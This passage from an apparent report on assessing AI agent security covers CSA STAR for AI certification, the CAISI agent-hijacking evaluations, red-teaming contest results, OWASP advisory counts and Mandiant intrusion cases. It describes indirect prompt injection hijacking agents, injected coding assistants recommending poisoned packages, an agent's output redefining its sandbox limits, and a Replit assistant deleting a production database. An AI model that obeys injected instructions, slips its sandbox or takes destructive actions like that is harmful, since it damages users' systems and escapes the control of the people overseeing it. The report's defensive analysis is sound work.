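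According to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025), Level 2 became available on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first to achieve it. It initially required an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed AI-CAIQ and a Valid-AI-ted score. An independent auditor had therefore examined the management system, but the organisation itself answered the detailed questions about AI security, and software graded those answers.

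The Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2* (2025) also allowed organisations to answer "yes" for a control with minor gaps, provided they documented the gaps and gave a plan and target date for fixing them. This encourages organisations to be honest about unfinished work, but it means customers have to read the explanations as well as count the "yes" answers.

The alliance called this an initial version and has since added routes through ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2, a type of audit report that many American customers request. A Type 1 SOC 2 report covers the design of controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period, often several months, so customers who want evidence of operation need this type.

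According to the audit firm Linford & Co's *CSA STAR for AI & ISO/IEC 42001*, STAR for AI also assigns ownership of each control, whereas ISO/IEC 42001 does not divide its requirements by role. This helps buyers. If the invoice company bought its agent as a finished service, it could use the supplier's entry to see which safeguards it still had to provide itself.

### The hijacking test of January 2025

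In red teaming, testers try to make the system fail, which produces evidence that audits don't provide. An early government example is *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which NIST's CAISI first released in January 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Hijacking here means indirect prompt injection that makes an agent carry out a harmful task.

The testers used AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces from researchers at ETH Zurich. In each scenario, an agent encountered data containing an attack while doing a legitimate task. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to AgentDojo's standard attacks.

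CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed new attacks for this model using a random subset of the tasks in one simulated workplace, then tested them on the tasks they had held back. The strongest standard attack had succeeded 11% of the time, compared with 81% for the strongest new one. The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's three other environments, which cover travel, banking and Slack messages, so an attacker might not need to know much about a particular company's set-up.

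Both measurements used the same model, so the increase from 11% to 81% came entirely from better attacks. A buyer who had seen only the lower figure would have badly overestimated the agent's security. Developers have since replaced that model several times, so the percentages are out of date.

CAISI also found that the average success rate across five harmful tasks rose from 57% with one attempt at each attack to 80% with 25 attempts. If every attack had an independent 57% chance of success on each attempt, almost all would have succeeded within 25 attempts. The 80% rate therefore suggests that some combinations of task and attack were much less likely to succeed than others.

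The five tasks also differed greatly in potential harm, from sending a stranger a harmless email to running a malicious program. CAISI therefore recommends reporting results for each task separately. For the invoice company, a 5% success rate for fraudulent payments would matter more than a 60% rate for unwanted but harmless emails.

### A larger contest in 2026

Dziemian and colleagues reported a similar contest in March 2026, with staff from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute among the co-authors. The success rate per attempt was as low as 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5, but participants found at least one successful attack on that model in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds (35%). They found at least one against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37.

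The contest's 0.5% can't be compared directly with CAISI's 81% from January 2025, because the contest counted every attempt, including participants' early failures, while CAISI measured how often one finished attack worked across many tasks. A company choosing a model would learn more from the share of scenarios broken, although that share also depends on how many people tried and how hard.

After the contest, the researchers reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, but those that had beaten the weakest models rarely worked on the strongest. One family of near-identical attacks succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models. An organisation that switches models after an attack may therefore still be vulnerable to it, especially if the new model is less robust.

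Ability, as measured by a difficult science test, was a poor guide to how well a model resisted attacks. The researchers found only a weak relationship between the two, and with 13 models it could easily have been due to chance. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* concludes that comparative tests can help users choose between models.

Companies whose models were being tested sponsored the contest and supplied co-authors, which gives them an interest in the result. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, so attackers could not deliberately go easy on one developer. CAISI also contributed to the analysis method.

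Gray Swan, the company that hosts the contest, has repeated it several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report*. The report also describes a three-week contest with prizes for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that surrounds a model and gives it tools. This second contest comes closer to testing deployed controls, because a harness can block an action that an attacker has tricked the model into proposing.

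Even a realistic public contest can't test PAY-04. To test it, the invoice company would have to send hostile invoices to its own agent, in a copy of the system that can't move real money, and check whether the payment service refused the resulting payments. Running the same invoices with PAY-04 switched off would show how many fraudulent payments the rule prevented and how many the model would have refused anyway. The results would be evidence of PAY-04's effect under test conditions, but they wouldn't show how often criminals will attempt this kind of fraud.

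### OWASP's record of agent incidents

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* draws on events outside the laboratory. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, the 2025 edition listed plausible threats, while the 2026 edition links nearly every category of agent risk to breach reports, vendors' security advisories and CVEs (entries in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities).

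VPN Central's *OWASP Releases Agentic AI Security Report With New Governance Guidance* reports that OWASP also collected GitHub data on 53 agent projects in April 2026. The workflow platform n8n had the most advisories, with 57, followed by Claude Code (22), AutoGPT (15), Dify (13) and Roo-Code (11).

These numbers don't show which projects are safer, because popular projects attract more researchers and conscientious maintainers publish more of the flaws those researchers find. OWASP links the number of advisories to adoption and community activity as well as autonomy. A project with no advisories may be secure, or nobody may have looked for flaws. A fair comparison would require at least each project's number of users and some measure of how thoroughly people had tested it.

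Individual vulnerabilities can provide better evidence about controls than the totals. Cursor and OpenAI's Codex CLI both had controls that would satisfy a checklist, but those controls had flaws. Cursor, a coding agent, could run a list of commands without asking the user, including `git branch`, which normally just lists or manages versions of code. An attacker who tampered with the environment could make such a command run something harmful, and Cursor would still run it without asking. Help Net Security also describes a flaw in Codex CLI that let the agent's own output redefine the limits of its sandbox.

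OWASP links prompt injection to six of its ten agentic risks, which indicates how many kinds of failure can start with an injection. The mapping doesn't show that injections caused 60% of incidents, because one category may contain hundreds of cases and another only a few, and a single case may belong in several categories. Help Net Security's headline therefore overstates what the mapping supports.

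By contrast, in OWASP's separate data for its LLM list, prompt injection wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone, according to Infosecurity Magazine. ReversingLabs reports that those counts come from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. They could therefore include flaws that researchers reported but no criminal had used.

OWASP attributes the low count of successful injection attacks in public databases to teams' hard work on prevention. If that is right, the low count is a sign that controls work, but it would also be low if criminals rarely tried or victims didn't notice. The databases contain almost no information about failed attempts, so we can't tell from them which explanation is correct.

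OWASP's shorter collections are also selective. OWASP describes its roundup for the second quarter of 2026 as six selected cases. Such cases show how attacks work, but they can't be used to estimate how often attacks happen.

### What Mandiant found in its investigations

Mandiant, Google's incident response business, sees cases that may never reach a public database. Its *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in September, combines its field observations with those of Google's threat intelligence group. It reports numerous incidents from March connected with a group it calls UNC6780. The attackers stole proprietary AI data and credentials for AI services, and used prompt injection to manipulate coding assistants and security scanners based on language models. Companies that used such a scanner as a safeguard therefore also gave the attackers another model to manipulate.

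In another investigation, an attacker hijacked a developer's session with an AI coding assistant at a software company. The assistant recommended a package that the attacker had poisoned. Installing it allowed the attacker to steal access tokens and spread a worm through about 100 internal code repositories. The attacker then poisoned a package published under the company's name, and a second employee installed it.

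Mandiant recommends checking every package an assistant suggests against approved lists and cryptographic checksums, keeping credentials away from extensions, and routing downloads through an internal repository. The second infection shows why the checksum matters, since a list that approved packages by name would probably have included the company's own. This is a reasonable inference from a single case, but Mandiant didn't compare companies with and without the check.

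Mandiant's cases are skewed towards serious intrusions at organisations that can afford outside investigators. A company that stops an attack on the first day with a simple control has no reason to call Mandiant. Mandiant's report can therefore show that a type of attack occurs and how it unfolds, but not what share of companies suffer it or how many avoid it through good controls.

Google also sells some of the remedies, and Mandiant names Google's Artifact Registry as an example of an internal repository. This commercial interest is a reason to separate the observed facts from the choice of product, particularly as other repositories offer the same checksum protection. It doesn't make the account of the intrusion unreliable.

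### Comparing adopters with non-adopters

To find out whether organisations that adopt a framework suffer fewer incidents than similar ones that don't, researchers would need to follow both groups over the same period. Advisory counts and investigators' case studies cannot provide this comparison.

Researchers would first have to define adoption. "Uses SAIF" could mean anything from completing the questionnaire to applying every control on the map. The STAR registry provides a public list of participants, and OWASP's new maturity model has five levels, from ad hoc use to governance that continually adapts. Researchers would still need to check which controls each organisation operated, since organisations that are all listed, or that claim the same level, could differ greatly.

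They would also need everyone to use the same definition of an incident. Help Net Security mentions a 2025 case in which a Replit coding assistant deleted a production database with no attacker involved. Some organisations would record this as a security incident and others as a software fault, although tighter permissions could have prevented it.

Better monitoring can make adopters of security controls appear to have more incidents than non-adopters. Suppose adopters have four real incidents a year for every 100 agents and detect 75% of them, while non-adopters have eight and detect 25%. The adopters would report three incidents and the non-adopters two, even though adoption had halved the true number. Researchers could reduce this bias by installing the same monitoring in both groups, or by counting events that are hard to miss, such as confirmed financial losses.

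Adopters probably also differ in other ways. They may have larger security budgets, which would lower their incident rate, or hold more valuable data, which would attract more attacks. Comparing companies of similar size, industry and exposure would help, as would measuring each company before and after adoption. A stronger design would introduce a control to randomly chosen teams first and to the rest a few months later. This could work for a payment check but is unlikely to work for a whole framework, because policies and training affect everyone in the organisation.

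Rare incidents also require a large sample. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of organisations in each group that have an incident during the year, the approximate number needed in each group is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

The two constants are for a conventional 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. If adoption reduced the yearly risk from 2% to 1%, the study would need about 2,300 organisations in each group. Few researchers could recruit that many, but insurers may help because they hold security questionnaires and claims.

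The invoice company can't run such a study, but it can test PAY-04 directly. Over a year, it could slip 30 realistic but harmless requests for new accounts into the clerks' normal work. If the clerks caught all 30, the company could be about 95% confident that they would miss fewer than one in ten similar requests. It would need about 300 tests without a miss, more than one every working day, to be as confident that they would miss fewer than one in 100.
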